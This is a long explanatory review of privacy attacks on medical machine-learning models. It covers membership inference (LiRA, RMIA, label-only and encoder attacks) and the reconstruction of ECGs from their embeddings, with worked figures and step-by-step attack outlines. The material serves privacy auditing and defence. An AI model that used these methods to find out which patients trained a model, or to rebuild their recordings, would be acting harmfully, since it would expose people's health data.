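LiRA used the same 256 shadow models for every image in these tests. Each took about six minutes to train, or roughly 26 hours in total. A large medical model would take far more compute to train. Carlini and colleagues found that the attack worked just as well when the shadow models' data did not overlap with the target's training data, so an attacker could use records from a different source if the patients were similar enough.

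An "offline" version of the attack takes less computation because it needs only models trained without the target's record, which the attacker can prepare before choosing a target. The attacker estimates how often such models would give a score at least as high as the one observed, which is 1.4% of the time for the first patient above. At an FPR of 0.1%, the offline version's TPR was at most 20% lower than that of the full attack with the same number of shadow models.

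### The strongest tests in 2025 and 2026

Much recent work tries to match LiRA with fewer shadow models. LiRA is still the main benchmark, according to *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors* (2026). *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (2023) introduced RMIA, the best-known alternative. For the record being tested, RMIA measures how much more probability the model gives to the correct answer than reference models give on average. It does the same for many random records from the population. The membership score is the share of those random records that the tested record exceeds on this measure by a set margin.

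RMIA's main advantage is that it needs fewer shadow models. Jebreel and colleagues report that LiRA falls to nearly random guessing with two shadow models, while RMIA needs only one to four to achieve comparable detection. This advantage disappears when more shadow models are available. *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (2025), which tested models adapted from existing ones, found that RMIA did not outperform LiRA and that neither improved much beyond 64 shadow models. Galichin and colleagues (2025) instead train shadow models to imitate the target's outputs. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), they reported better results than LiRA on images, though training the shadow models still required the most computation.

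*Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (Niu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) introduced PL-MIA, which seems to be the strongest published result from 2026. PL-MIA combines LiRA's test with RMIA's comparisons against random records. Training on a record usually makes a model's scores on it less variable as well as higher, and LiRA's test uses this drop in variability, which RMIA does not use. If the "with" models in the worked example had a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 0.5, a score of 2.1 would favour membership by 21 to 1 instead of 11 to 1.

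PL-MIA also accounts for how far the target's record beats each random record, whereas RMIA records only whether it does so by the margin. PL-MIA turns each comparison into a p-value, which measures how surprising the result would be for a non-member, and combines the p-values by a rule that gives the most weight to the strongest evidence. Niu and colleagues report a TPR more than 25% higher than that of strong earlier attacks at low false-positive rates. Their attacker can copy the target model's design and training method and can draw data from the same population. A hospital auditing its own model could do this easily, but a stranger would find it difficult.

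The best attack also depends on the attacker's resources. *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks using only five shadow models. On CIFAR-100, a threshold on a confidence measure, set separately for each class, was 82% accurate, against 75% for RMIA and 74% for LiRA. At an FPR of 0.1%, the simple threshold detected 8.9% of members, RMIA 9.4% and LiRA 2.5%. LiRA probably did badly because five models are too few to estimate its means and spreads well. These figures are for an auditor who knows the true members and can choose the best settings. Without that knowledge, LiRA's accuracy fell to 67%, while the simple threshold's fell only to 80%. On a subset of ImageNet, however, the simple threshold's accuracy fell from 63% to 56%.

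A hospital that tests its model by running LiRA with only a few shadow models could therefore conclude that the model is safer than it is. It would do better to train at least 64 shadow models, or to use several attacks and take the worst result.

### Attacks that see only the predicted label

An organisation might hide the score and return only the diagnosis. The simplest remaining attack is to call a record a member if the diagnosis is correct. This attack cannot separate members from non-members whom the model also diagnoses correctly, and a good model diagnoses most people correctly.

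*Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang, 2020) introduced two attacks that work better than checking whether the model's label is correct. In one, the attacker sends the target model many records similar to its training data, collects the labels it returns and trains a shadow model on them. The shadow model imitates the target closely enough that its loss tends to be lower on the target's training records, even though it never trained on them. On the most overfitted of the paper's CIFAR-10 models, this attack had an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.815 for checking correctness.

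The other attack needs no extra data. The attacker alters the record little by little until the predicted label changes. For an ECG, the attacker might add more and more noise to the trace until the diagnosis switches from "irregular rhythm" to "normal". Training usually leaves members further from the point where the label changes, so a record that needs a larger alteration is more likely to be a member.

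Finding the smallest alteration that changes a record's label takes many queries. *OSLO* (Peng, Maji and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best earlier label-only attacks needed about 6,000 per record, and introduces an attack that needs one. The attacker uses other models to prepare an alteration meant to change the label, then sends the altered record to the target model once. If the label stays the same, the record is probably a member. On a CIFAR-100 model, OSLO's TPR was at least 7 times that of earlier label-only attacks at an FPR of 1%, and at least 22 times at 0.1%. The earlier attacks detected so few members at these rates that even a 22-fold improvement may leave most members undetected.

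Attackers usually lose some accuracy without scores. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) explains that a label carries strictly less information than the full set of probabilities, so label-only attacks should not generally do better than attacks that use scores. It notes exceptions, including models whose owners distort the scores as a defence and models trained on many altered copies of each record.

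### Combining a person's records

A day-long heart recording cut into ten-second stretches gives 8,640 records of one person. An attacker who has several of these records can average their scores, which reduces the random variation and keeps the effect of training.

Suppose membership raises each record's score by 0.2 standard deviations. With one record, the AUC is 0.56, barely better than guessing. The average of n independent scores has a standard deviation √n times smaller, so averaging 100 scores turns the same shift into 2 standard deviations and raises the AUC to 0.92.

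But records from one person are rarely independent. If every pair of a person's n scores has correlation r, the variance of their average is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n times that of a single score. The table shows the AUC for different values of r, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Records averaged | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
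| 100 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

With a correlation of just 0.1, most of the gain disappears, and even unlimited records would not raise the AUC above about 0.67. Much of this correlation may arise because one person's ECGs are all easy or all hard for the model. An attacker with shadow models can remove that part by subtracting from each record's score the score it would normally get if the model had not trained on that person.

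Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) studied pooling in robotics in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*. They attacked models that take a camera image and an instruction and return a robot's next movement. The training data consist of demonstrations, each a sequence of movements. The researchers trained the models on half of the demonstrations in each of four collections and kept the rest as non-members. Their attack measured how far the model's movement was from the demonstrated one, since a smaller error suggests membership.

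On the OpenVLA model, the AUC for a single movement was between 0.91 and 0.94 across four collections. Averaging over a whole demonstration raised it to 1.00 on all four. On π0-fast, the average AUC was 0.97 with or without this step. But the step raised the average true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where performance matters most, from 29% to 97%.

Pooling scores across a demonstration does not help if the scores for single movements carry no signal about membership. With a generic instruction in place of the original and only OpenVLA's confidence as the score, the AUC was 0.50 (chance) for single movements and between 0.48 and 0.57 for whole demonstrations.

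These results probably exaggerate what pooling would achieve against a hospital's model. The researchers trained OpenVLA on only about 200 demonstrations per collection and repeated them many times, which encourages memorisation. They also tested only 100 non-member demonstrations at a time. Zero false positives among 100 is compatible with a true FPR of up to about 3%, so the pooled figures for an FPR of 0.1% are less certain than they look.

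### Why some patients are much more exposed

Knolle and colleagues' audit, published in June 2026, found that membership inference had an AUC close to 1 for some patients, even though the average over all patients was near chance. Earlier studies had looked only at the average, according to Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. The audit covered seven datasets, including one of 21,799 ECGs and another of 377,110 chest X-rays.

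A statement from the Technical University of Munich, *Attackers can extract information about individual patients from AI models* (2026), reports "near-100 percent certainty" for some patients, but that certainty also depends on how likely the patient was to be a member before the attack. If a patient's AUC is 0.99 and the scores follow normal distributions with equal spreads, the attack has a true positive rate of about 58% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A positive result then raises a prior probability of 1% to about 85%, and one of 50% to 99.8%.

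The attacker can also find out which patients are exposed before querying the hospital's model. Using shadow models, the attacker can measure how much training on a patient's record changes the score, and then target only the patients for whom the change is large.

Ruth Ntumba writes in her account of the study for Imperial College London that patients were significantly more likely to be identifiable if they belonged to a group under-represented by disease, demographic characteristics or the way their data was collected. Knolle told Physics World that patients from such minorities tended to be over-represented in the top 1% of risk. TUM adds that some medical models are less accurate for minority patients, who may therefore benefit less from them despite bearing more of the privacy risk.

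Unusual records are more exposed because the model has fewer similar examples to learn from. If a thousand patients have similar ECGs, leaving one out changes little, since the model can learn the same pattern from the other 999. If only one patient has a particular abnormality, the model's performance on it depends largely on whether that patient's ECG was in the training data. A wrong diagnosis in the training data also increases exposure, because no general pattern predicts it and the model can fit it only by memorising the record. When Chen and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of the training images, the accuracy of their best attack rose from 82% to 87%.

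### Model size, training time and demographics

Larger models can fit more of the detail in individual records. Ntumba reports that the number of patients at high risk in Knolle and colleagues' audit increased as models became larger and more complex.

Askari and Golnari (2026) examined the causes more closely in *Demographic Encoding Is Not Exposure*. They trained small classifiers to diagnose disease from the embeddings of existing chest X-ray encoders, which they left unchanged. For each setting they trained 200 classifiers, each on a random half of 10,500 patients, and applied a likelihood-ratio attack to the classifiers' scores. The table shows one run with an encoder called RAD-DINO. The diagnostic AUC measures how well the classifier detects disease in new patients. The last column counts a patient as exposed if the attack has an AUC of at least 0.9 on any of the patient's images.

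| Classifier | Diagnostic AUC | Attack AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Exposed patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.779 | 0.694 | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Network with 8 units, 30 passes through the data | 0.665 | 0.552 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Network with 64 units, 30 passes | 0.765 | 0.689 | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Network with 512 units, 5 passes | 0.770 | 0.694 | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| Network with 512 units, 30 passes | 0.770 | 0.907 | 12.6% | 59.3% |

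Training the largest network for 30 passes instead of 5 did not improve its diagnoses, but it raised the share of exposed patients from 2.9% to 59.3%. The linear classifier was slightly more accurate and exposed far fewer patients. A developer who looked only at diagnostic performance would see no reason to avoid the model that exposed the most patients. RAD-DINO's training data included images from this dataset, so the figures could differ for an encoder not trained on them.

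The last column also shows why it matters how an audit combines a patient's records. Scoring each patient by their most exposed image gives patients with many images more chances of a high score, even if that score is partly luck. With this method, the number of images alone explained 19% to 33% of the variation in exposure between patients. When Askari and Golnari used the average over a patient's images or picked one at random, the number of images mostly explained 4% or less.

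Starting from an existing model can reduce leakage. Chen and colleagues compared classifiers trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 with classifiers adapted from a model already trained on ImageNet. Their simple confidence attack was 82% accurate against the classifiers trained from scratch and 58% accurate against the adapted ones, where the best attack reached 73%. They attribute the difference to the smaller adjustments that developers make when adapting a model. These figures cover only the data used for the adaptation, not people in the original training data.

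Askari and Golnari mainly asked whether patients are more exposed when an embedding strongly reflects their sex, age or race. They found almost no connection, even though information about who someone is might help to single them out. On one of their two datasets, all 72 correlations they tested were close enough to zero to count as no effect. On the other, the only exceptions were six results for age, where stronger encoding went with lower exposure.

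Removing demographic information from the embeddings did not stop the attack either. Its AUC on the most exposed classifier was 0.907 before and 0.913 after. A small neural network could still recover the patient's sex almost perfectly, so the removal was incomplete and this evidence is weaker. Removal did make one set of classifiers fairer. They had missed disease more often in patients under 40 than in the largest age group, and that gap fell from 16.7 to 5.4 percentage points. Removal may therefore be worthwhile for fairness, but a hospital shouldn't count it as a privacy measure.

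This is consistent with Knolle and colleagues' finding about under-represented groups. Askari and Golnari measured how strongly an embedding encodes a patient's demographics, whereas Knolle and colleagues looked at how common the patient's group was in the training data. Askari and Golnari note that group size explained part of the earlier result. In their own study, the best predictors of exposure were unusual medical features, such as several abnormalities in one image, rare findings, or few similar patients in the dataset. But most of the variation in exposure between patients remained unexplained, so a hospital can't reliably identify the exposed patients by looking for unusual cases and has to test for exposure instead.

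### When the attacker has a different recording

Most of these attacks assume the attacker has the same record the model trained on. An ECG from the target's phone or another clinic is a different recording of the same heart. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on a patient's old records changes a model's predictions on that patient's later ones.

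Researchers trained 200 models on each of four datasets of ECGs, chest X-rays and emergency department records, giving each model the earlier records of a random half of the patients. For each patient, they compared the models trained on that patient's earlier records with the rest, testing both groups on the patient's later records, which no model had trained on. As a check, they split the models at random instead and found no significant differences between the groups in any dataset.

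In the emergency department data, 2.25% of later records showed a significant change with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The figure was 0.12% for a neural network and 0.04% for a simple linear model. For the records used to train the models, the figures were 93.5%, 3.6% and 0.8%. The signal is therefore much rarer in later records, but it doesn't always disappear. Across the datasets, some predicted probabilities changed by more than 70 percentage points, and in one ECG dataset the effect was still detectable in recordings made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

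A different recording of the target will therefore usually be much less useful to an attacker than the original, but may occasionally be enough. The researchers did not run membership attacks on the later records, so how often such an attack would succeed is unknown.

The effect can also harm patients when nobody is attacking the model. In the researchers' example, a woman who contributed three normal ECGs to the training data later has a heart attack. The model partly recognises the pattern of her earlier recordings and gives the heart attack a lower probability than it would for a patient whose data it had not trained on. In simulations, models were significantly less likely to detect new conditions in patients whose earlier records they had trained on. They were more accurate for patients whose health had not changed, which could make a model look better than it is. The number of missed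 diagnoses was modest, and the researchers chose data with more new conditions than usual, so the rate in ordinary care is unknown.

A hospital could avoid this by not using the model on people whose data trained it, but de-identification makes them hard to find. Keeping a list of contributors for doctors to check would itself reveal who took part. The researchers suggest hospitals could use membership inference to find affected patients, but running it for every patient would be expensive, and anyone it missed would remain unprotected.

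## How embeddings reveal who was in the training data

An encoder returns only an embedding, with no diagnosis, confidence or loss, so it gives score-based attacks little information. But training affects where the encoder places its training records relative to other records and to altered copies of themselves, and an attacker can measure these relative positions from embeddings alone.

### How contrastive training leaves a trace

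Contrastive training is the self-supervised method that makes an encoder give similar embeddings to altered copies of the same record. For an ECG, the alterations might be added noise or a small shift in time. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

sim(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Let s⁺ be the similarity between two copies of one record, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the similarities between one of those copies and copies of other records. The loss is

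−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)) ],

where τ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity.

Suppose τ is 0.1 and one copy of a record has a similarity of 0.3 to each of 100 copies of other records. The loss is 1.04 if the record's own two copies have a similarity of 0.7, and 0.22 if their similarity is 0.9. Training reduces this loss, so it pulls a record's copies together and pushes other records away.

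Like a classifier, the encoder learns patterns that apply to everyone, but over hundreds of passes through the data it also adjusts to particular training records. It then places copies of those records closer together than copies of a record it wasn't trained on. Developers usually calculate the loss after a few extra layers, which they discard once training ends. An outsider sees the vector from before those layers and can't recalculate the loss exactly, but the adjustment to training records affects that vector too.

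### Similarity between altered copies

The first attack on contrastive encoders, which Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021) introduced in *EncoderMI*, measures how close together the copies are:

1. The attacker makes several altered copies of the target's record, normally ten.
2. The attacker sends each copy to the encoder and receives ten embeddings.
3. The attacker calculates the cosine similarity of every pair. With n copies there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten copies give 45 numbers.
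4. A classifier decides from those numbers whether the record is a member. A simpler version averages them and calls the record a member if the average is above a threshold.

The attacker learns what similarities to expect by training a shadow encoder on some records and leaving others out.

Liu and colleagues tested the attack on encoders they trained on 10,000 photographs for 1,600 passes, using the first version of MoCo, a contrastive method from Facebook. On CIFAR-10, with equal numbers of members and non-members, the attack was 91.4% accurate when the attacker knew the kind of data, the network design and the training method. An attacker who guessed all three wrong still reached 86.2%. The simple threshold on average similarity reached 86.6% with full knowledge, so most of the signal comes from how similar the copies are on average.

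A classifier built on the encoder leaked much less. Liu and colleagues trained such classifiers on separate photographs, then used their confidence scores to try to identify members of the encoder's training data. Accuracy was between 47% and 55%, close to chance. The attack was an older type that makes no separate estimate for each record, so a stronger one might be more accurate. Still, the result suggests that a hospital exposes less of the encoder's training data by returning only a classifier's score than by returning the embedding.

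Longer training made the encoder easier to attack. As the number of passes grew, the average similarity between copies rose for members and fell for non-members. The attack also worked better on encoders with smaller training sets. Stopping training early reduced the attack's accuracy, but it also made classifiers built on the encoder less accurate.

Liu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, an encoder that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and text, and reported accuracies of 66% to 75%. These results are weak evidence. OpenAI had not published the training data, so the researchers treated photographs from Google and Flickr searches as likely members. To get images that were certain to be non-members, they joined two photographs into one. An encoder might well treat joined photographs differently from ordinary ones even if it had trained on neither.

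### Distances to reference records

An attacker can also measure how far the target's embedding lies from those of other records. *Similarity Distribution based Membership Inference Attack on Person Re-identification* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces this attack, SD-MI, against encoders that recognise the same pedestrian in pictures from different cameras. Developers train these encoders with labels identifying the person in each picture, so the training is not contrastive in the sense above, but it also pulls matching images together and pushes the rest apart.

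The attacker sends the target image x and a set of reference images r₁, r₂, …, r_N. The encoder f returns an embedding for each, and the attacker calculates the squared distances

dᵢ = ‖f(x) − f(rᵢ)‖².

In these models, training images were further from the reference images on average than new images were. No single distance was informative, so the attacker gives all the distances to a classifier. Before this step, a second small network multiplies each distance by a weight between 0 and 1, which depends on the target's embedding, so that the most useful reference images count for more.

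SD-MI was between 81% and 92% accurate across three network designs and two image datasets. A classifier given the embedding itself was between 73% and 81% accurate. But the attacker already knew 2,000 member images, and the members and non-members in the tests were different pedestrians. Many of the people in the 2,000 known images must also have appeared in the 6,000 member images used for testing. The classifier could therefore have done well partly by recognising pedestrians it had already seen, which would not help it identify other pedestrians in the training data.

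Gao and colleagues compared SD-MI with an earlier attack that measures how tightly one person's images cluster. On one encoder, the earlier attack's accuracy was 72.4% with two other images of the person, 78.6% with four and 82.9% with all of them. Someone with many ECG recordings on file could be similarly exposed, though ECG encoders trained without identity labels are less likely to cluster one person's recordings. Wang and colleagues' audit of ECG encoders also uses distances, measured from the target to its nearest neighbours.

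### The vector itself

The direct classifier is a small neural network trained to tell members' embeddings from non-members'. The attacker sends one unaltered record, receives its embedding v, and gives v to the network without computing any similarities or distances.

Liu and colleagues tried to infer membership from the embedding vector itself and did no better than guessing, with accuracies between 49.5% and 50.7%. They concluded that the vector does not show whether the encoder has overfitted a record. In *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the vector sometimes does show this, and more clearly than similarities between vectors do.

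The most likely explanation is that the attackers trained their classifiers on embeddings from different encoders. Liu and colleagues trained theirs on embeddings from a shadow encoder and then used it on the target encoder. Sun and colleagues' attacker trained on the target encoder's own embeddings of records whose membership was already known. Contrastive training does little to fix what each number in the vector represents, so the 17th number may reflect one feature in the shadow encoder and an unrelated one in the target. Cosine similarities don't have this problem, because they depend on the angles between vectors and mean the same thing in both encoders.

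### The length of the vector

Sun and colleagues looked for what the direct classifier might be using and found that embeddings of members and non-members differ in length. In a MoCo encoder, non-members' embeddings were longer on average, and the gap persisted as training went on. The loss uses cosine similarity, which ignores length, so it does not directly explain the gap.

Their attack, LpLA, sends the target's record once and calculates the length of the embedding v,

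L = (|v₁|ᵖ + |v₂|ᵖ + … + |vₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p),

which for p = 2 is the ordinary length. The attacker has already measured the lengths for some known members and non-members, and has fitted a normal distribution to each group. With equal numbers of each, the attacker calls the target a member if

N(L; μ_m, σ_m) > N(L; μ_n, σ_n),

where N is the height of the normal curve and the μ and σ are the groups' means and standard deviations. Suppose members' lengths average 10 and non-members' 11, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A length of 10.2 is exp(−0.08)/exp(−1.28), or about 3.3, times as likely for a member.

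This resembles LiRA, but LiRA fits separate curves for each record, while LpLA uses the same two curves for all records. Some records will have short embeddings even if the encoder never trained on them, and LpLA will wrongly label these as members, just as a loss threshold does with easy ECGs. A provider could remove the p = 2 signal by rescaling every embedding to length 1, but this would not affect the cosine similarities that EncoderMI uses.

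The attacks also differ in how many queries they need. The last column below gives the number each attack needs to learn from 2,000 known members and 2,000 known non-members, as in Sun and colleagues' tests.

| Attack | What the attacker sends for each target | What the attacker computes | Queries needed to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| EncoderMI | Ten altered copies | 45 similarities between the copies | 40,000 |
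| SD-MI | The record | Distances to 2,000 reference records | 6,000 |
| Direct classifier | The record | The output of a classifier on the embedding | 4,000 |
| LpLA | The record | The length of the embedding | 4,000 |

When Sun and colleagues restricted the number of queries, LpLA lost the least accuracy, because estimating two means and two spreads takes far fewer examples than training a neural network.

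Encoders that learn by filling in hidden parts of a record are open to similar attacks. Sun and colleagues describe one that compares the embeddings of different parts of the same image. In another, the attacker trains a decoder to rebuild images from embeddings and treats a low reconstruction error as a sign of membership.

### What happens as encoders improve

Sun and colleagues compared three versions of MoCo in their main experiment. The first compares each altered copy with a store of embeddings from recent images. The second uses stronger alterations and an extra layer at the end of the network. The third compares each copy with the other images in the same batch and adds more layers. The team trained every encoder on 20,000 images for 2,000 passes, then tested each attack on 8,000 other members and 8,000 other non-members.

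The next table gives their CIFAR-100 results for two standard network designs, ResNet-18 and ViT-Small. The "usefulness" column is the share of new images that a simple program classified correctly using the 20 training images with the most similar embeddings. The other columns give the attacks' accuracy, and guessing would achieve 50%.

| Encoder | Usefulness | EncoderMI | SD-MI | Direct classifier |
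|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, MoCo-v1 | 42.7% | 50.0% | 51.0% | 50.5% |
| ResNet-18, MoCo-v2 | 52.3% | 59.2% | 67.4% | 61.8% |
| ResNet-18, MoCo-v3 | 52.1% | 74.7% | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| ViT-Small, MoCo-v1 | 41.6% | 51.8% | 49.4% | 50.8% |
| ViT-Small, MoCo-v2 | 50.9% | 51.5% | 51.4% | 50.9% |
| ViT-Small, MoCo-v3 | 56.2% | 62.2% | 65.8% | 78.8% |

On ResNet-50, a larger network, all four attacks were between 91% and 97% accurate against MoCo-v3, and LpLA was the best at 96.8%.

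Sun and colleagues conclude that more useful encoders generally leak more. The overall trend supports this, but some individual comparisons don't. Training ResNet-18 with MoCo-v3 instead of MoCo-v2 made it no more useful, yet EncoderMI's accuracy rose by more than 15 percentage points. ViT-Small became considerably more useful when trained with MoCo-v2 instead of MoCo-v1, but every attack stayed close to chance. The training method therefore seems to affect leakage separately from usefulness, and a developer may be able to make an encoder more useful without making it leak more.

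Sun and colleagues' near-chance results for MoCo-v1 are also hard to reconcile with those of Liu and colleagues, whose attack was over 90% accurate on an encoder trained with the same method. Sun and colleagues trained on twice as many images, which should reduce leakage, but made more passes over them, which should increase it. They also used a smaller store of comparison embeddings than in MoCo's official setting. Neither paper explains the difference, so a developer shouldn't assume that MoCo-v1 is private.

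Two features of the experiment favour the attacker. The first is that the encoder was trained for a long time on a small dataset. It processed each image 2,000 times, while MoCo's developers trained their published ResNet-50 encoders on the much larger ImageNet for 800 passes with version 2 and 300 with version 3. A hospital might well have only 20,000 ECGs, but it would not necessarily train on them for so long.

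The attacker also knew 2,000 members of the training set, a tenth of the total. Few strangers would know that many, but a hospital that contributed its own patients' records to a shared encoder might. Liu and colleagues warn that one hospital in such a partnership could identify another's patients. An attacker without known members would have to train a shadow encoder, which worked well for Liu and colleagues on small photographs but would take far more data and computing power for a large medical encoder.

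Sun and colleagues checked LpLA's signal on MoCo's published ResNet-50 encoder and found clearly different embedding lengths for members and non-members. But the members came from ImageNet and the non-members from CIFAR-100, whose images are tiny, so the lengths may only have reflected which dataset an image came from.

### Reading the low false-positive figures

Sun and colleagues also report the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. These figures must be percentages, because several of the entries for ResNet-50 are above 1, which is impossible for a fraction. An entry of about 0.100 therefore means a TPR of about 0.1%, not 10%, and the attack does no better than guessing.

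The attacks' detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate (FPR) are much less alarming than their accuracies. The best attack on ResNet-18 detected 0.34% of members, and the best on ViT-Small detected 0.38%. The highest rate for any encoder was 5.9%, for SD-MI on a ResNet-50 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs. By comparison, LiRA detected 27.6% of members at the same FPR against Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-100 classifier.

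Even these figures may not come from a test at a strict threshold. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the ratio of correct to wrong accusations equals TPR/FPR. For the direct classifier on ResNet-18 with MoCo-v3, 77.0% of accusations were correct, so the ratio is 0.770/0.230, or 3.35. Multiplying it by 0.1% gives 0.335%, and the column lists 0.336%. The same calculation reproduces all 18 entries for ResNet-18 and ViT-Small to within rounding.

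The researchers appear to have taken the ratio of true to false positive rates at the attack's ordinary threshold, where it wrongly flagged about 22% of non-members, and assumed that the same ratio holds at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The real TPR there could be higher or lower. At the ordinary threshold, being flagged multiplies a person's odds of membership by about 3.35. If 1% of candidates are members, that raises a flagged person's probability of membership to only 3.3%.

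### An audit of brain-signal encoders

All the attacks so far were on photographs. The closest study of medical signals in this group is *Pretrained, Frozen, Still Leaking* (Tai, 2026), which audits BIOT, LaBraM and EEGPT, three encoders for electroencephalograms (EEGs), which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Tai left the encoders unchanged, trained small classifiers on their embeddings, and ran LiRA against those classifiers. Across eight combinations of encoder and dataset, the AUC ranged from 0.50 to 0.70.

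The attack behind that range tested only whether a recording had helped to train the small classifier, so the range does not show that the encoders keep their own training data private. Testing whether a recording was in an encoder's training data would have required retraining the encoders, which Tai leaves to later work. Tai also used only six pairs of shadow models, too few for LiRA to work at full strength, and reported a pooled AUC, which can be low even when a few people are highly exposed.

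The embeddings revealed much more about the recordings themselves. Tai trained decoders to recover each recording's spectrum, the signal's strength at each frequency. For people whose recordings had not trained the decoder, the correlation between the recovered and true spectra was 0.28 to 0.45 higher than with random or shuffled embeddings.

A more practical test used overnight recordings from 13 people. A classifier trained on eight of them predicted which of five sleep stages the other five people were in. Its accuracy, averaged over the stages, was 51%, compared with 20% for guessing. An attacker with examples from each of 20 people could also match a new BIOT embedding to the right person 95% of the time. In the sleep data, such matches were correct only 20% of the time.

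These results show that a low membership AUC is a poor reason to treat embeddings as safe to publish, which is the main argument of Tai's paper. They concern anyone whose recording becomes an embedding, whether or not that person took part in training, and they do not show a failure of participation privacy.

Changing encoders would not necessarily stop an attacker. Tai trained a decoder on one encoder's embeddings, then used a linear formula to convert another encoder's embeddings into the same form. The decoder still recovered some of the spectrum from new people's embeddings in all six pairings of the three encoders. An attacker would need both encoders' embeddings of the same recordings to learn the formula.

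### Why the defences failed

Tai tried adding random noise to the embeddings before release. With heavy noise, an attacker could match BIOT embeddings to the right person only 26% of the time, but the correlation measure for the spectrum was still 0.35, down from 0.84 without noise. Cutting the embedding to 16 numbers still left 77% of matches correct.

Tai also trained the small classifiers with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can affect the trained classifier. A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stricter limit. The table gives the results for a classifier that tells sleep from waking. "Attribute gain" is how much better the classifier did than one trained on meaningless embeddings.

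| ε | Accuracy, averaged over sleep and waking | Attribute gain | Membership AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 91.2% | 0.401 | 0.514 |
| 8 | 91.1% | 0.399 | 0.516 |
| 4 | 90.9% | 0.400 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 64.2% | 0.119 | 0.498 |

Tai concludes that no setting stopped the leak while keeping the classifier useful, but the attribute that leaked was the sleep state, which the classifier was meant to detect. The attribute gain is the accuracy minus a baseline of roughly 50%, so no defence could have reduced it much without making the classifier worse. The membership AUC was already close to 0.5 without any protection, so differential privacy could hardly improve it.

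The test also applied differential privacy only to the classifier's training, which could not change the embeddings. Differential privacy protects the data used in the training it is applied to. The encoder had already been trained without it and returned exactly the same embeddings as before. If a hospital adds a classifier trained with differential privacy to an ordinary encoder, it protects the patients whose records trained the classifier, but anyone who can still obtain the embeddings can attack the encoder as if the classifier did not exist.

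### Rebuilding an ECG from its embedding

An organisation that publishes embeddings in place of ECGs assumes that nobody can turn them back into ECGs. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Inversion from ECG Foundation Model*, show that this is often possible. Their attack, SHINE, needs only limited access to the encoder:

1. The attacker sends the encoder some ECGs and records the embeddings that come back.
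2. A first network, the mapper, learns from these pairs to imitate the encoder. The attacker uses it to generate many more pairs without further queries.
3. A second network, the inverter, learns from the pairs to turn an embedding into a waveform.
4. The attacker gives the inverter an embedding from somebody else's ECG.

Lee and colleagues tested SHINE on four ECG encoders, training it on one public collection of recordings and evaluating it on another. To check whether the rebuilt ECGs kept medical information, they ran the same disease classifiers on the originals and the reconstructions. For the ST-MEM encoder, with 1,000 queries, the AUC on the reconstructions was 99.6% of the AUC on the originals. This ratio measures how much information about disease survived, not how accurately the waveforms were rebuilt.

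A few hundred numbers can represent the 60,000 measurements in an ECG because the recording is highly repetitive. Ten seconds contain roughly ten similar heartbeats, and four of the twelve leads can be calculated from two others. An encoder useful for diagnosis also has to keep the features cardiologists look for.

The risk from inverting embeddings depends on whose embeddings an outsider can see. Someone who submits an ECG and gets back its embedding already has the waveform, so inversion gives them nothing new. But if a hospital publishes its patients' embeddings as a supposedly safe substitute for their recordings, or a thief copies them from a database, withholding the raw signals does little to protect the patients.

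Publishing the training patients' embeddings would also make membership inference almost trivial. An attacker with the target's ECG and access to the encoder could compute the ECG's embedding and look for the same vector in the published list. An encoder normally returns the same output for the same input, so a match would be close to proof that the target was in the training data. The attacker would not need shadow models or known members.

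Medical images have so far proved harder to rebuild. *Reconstructing Training Images from Foundation Model Parameters in the Healthcare Domain* (2026) tested an attack on models adapted to new medical data. The attacker has the adapted model's weights and tries to recover the embeddings of the new training images from them, then turn those embeddings into pictures. Across sixteen models and seven datasets, recovering embeddings worked better for X-rays than for pathology or eye images, but the attack never produced a recognisable image. The researchers judge the current risk to be low.

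They also found that linear probing, where the encoder is left unchanged and only a linear classifier is trained on its embeddings, consistently stopped the whole attack. However, Askari and Golnari's membership inference attack still worked on a linear classifier trained this way.

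## An audit of ECG encoders, and how far its results can be trusted

In April 2026 Wang and colleagues published what they describe as the first systematic study of membership inference on ECG encoders. They concluded that restricting access to raw signals or labels is "insufficient to guarantee participation privacy". Their results range from no detectable leak to perfect detection, and the highest figures come from datasets with very few people.

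### Five datasets and twenty encoders

All five datasets are on PhysioNet, a public repository of physiological recordings. The audit does not report how many people each dataset covers, but the datasets' documentation does.

- BUTQDB covers 15 people who wore a mobile recorder for at least 24 hours of everyday life, according to Nemcova, Smisek and colleagues (2020), in *Brno University of Technology ECG Quality Database (BUT QDB)*.
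- CHFDB covers 15 people with severe heart failure. PhysioNet's *BIDMC Congestive Heart Failure Database* gives about 20 hours of ECG for each, recorded at Beth Israel Hospital in Boston.
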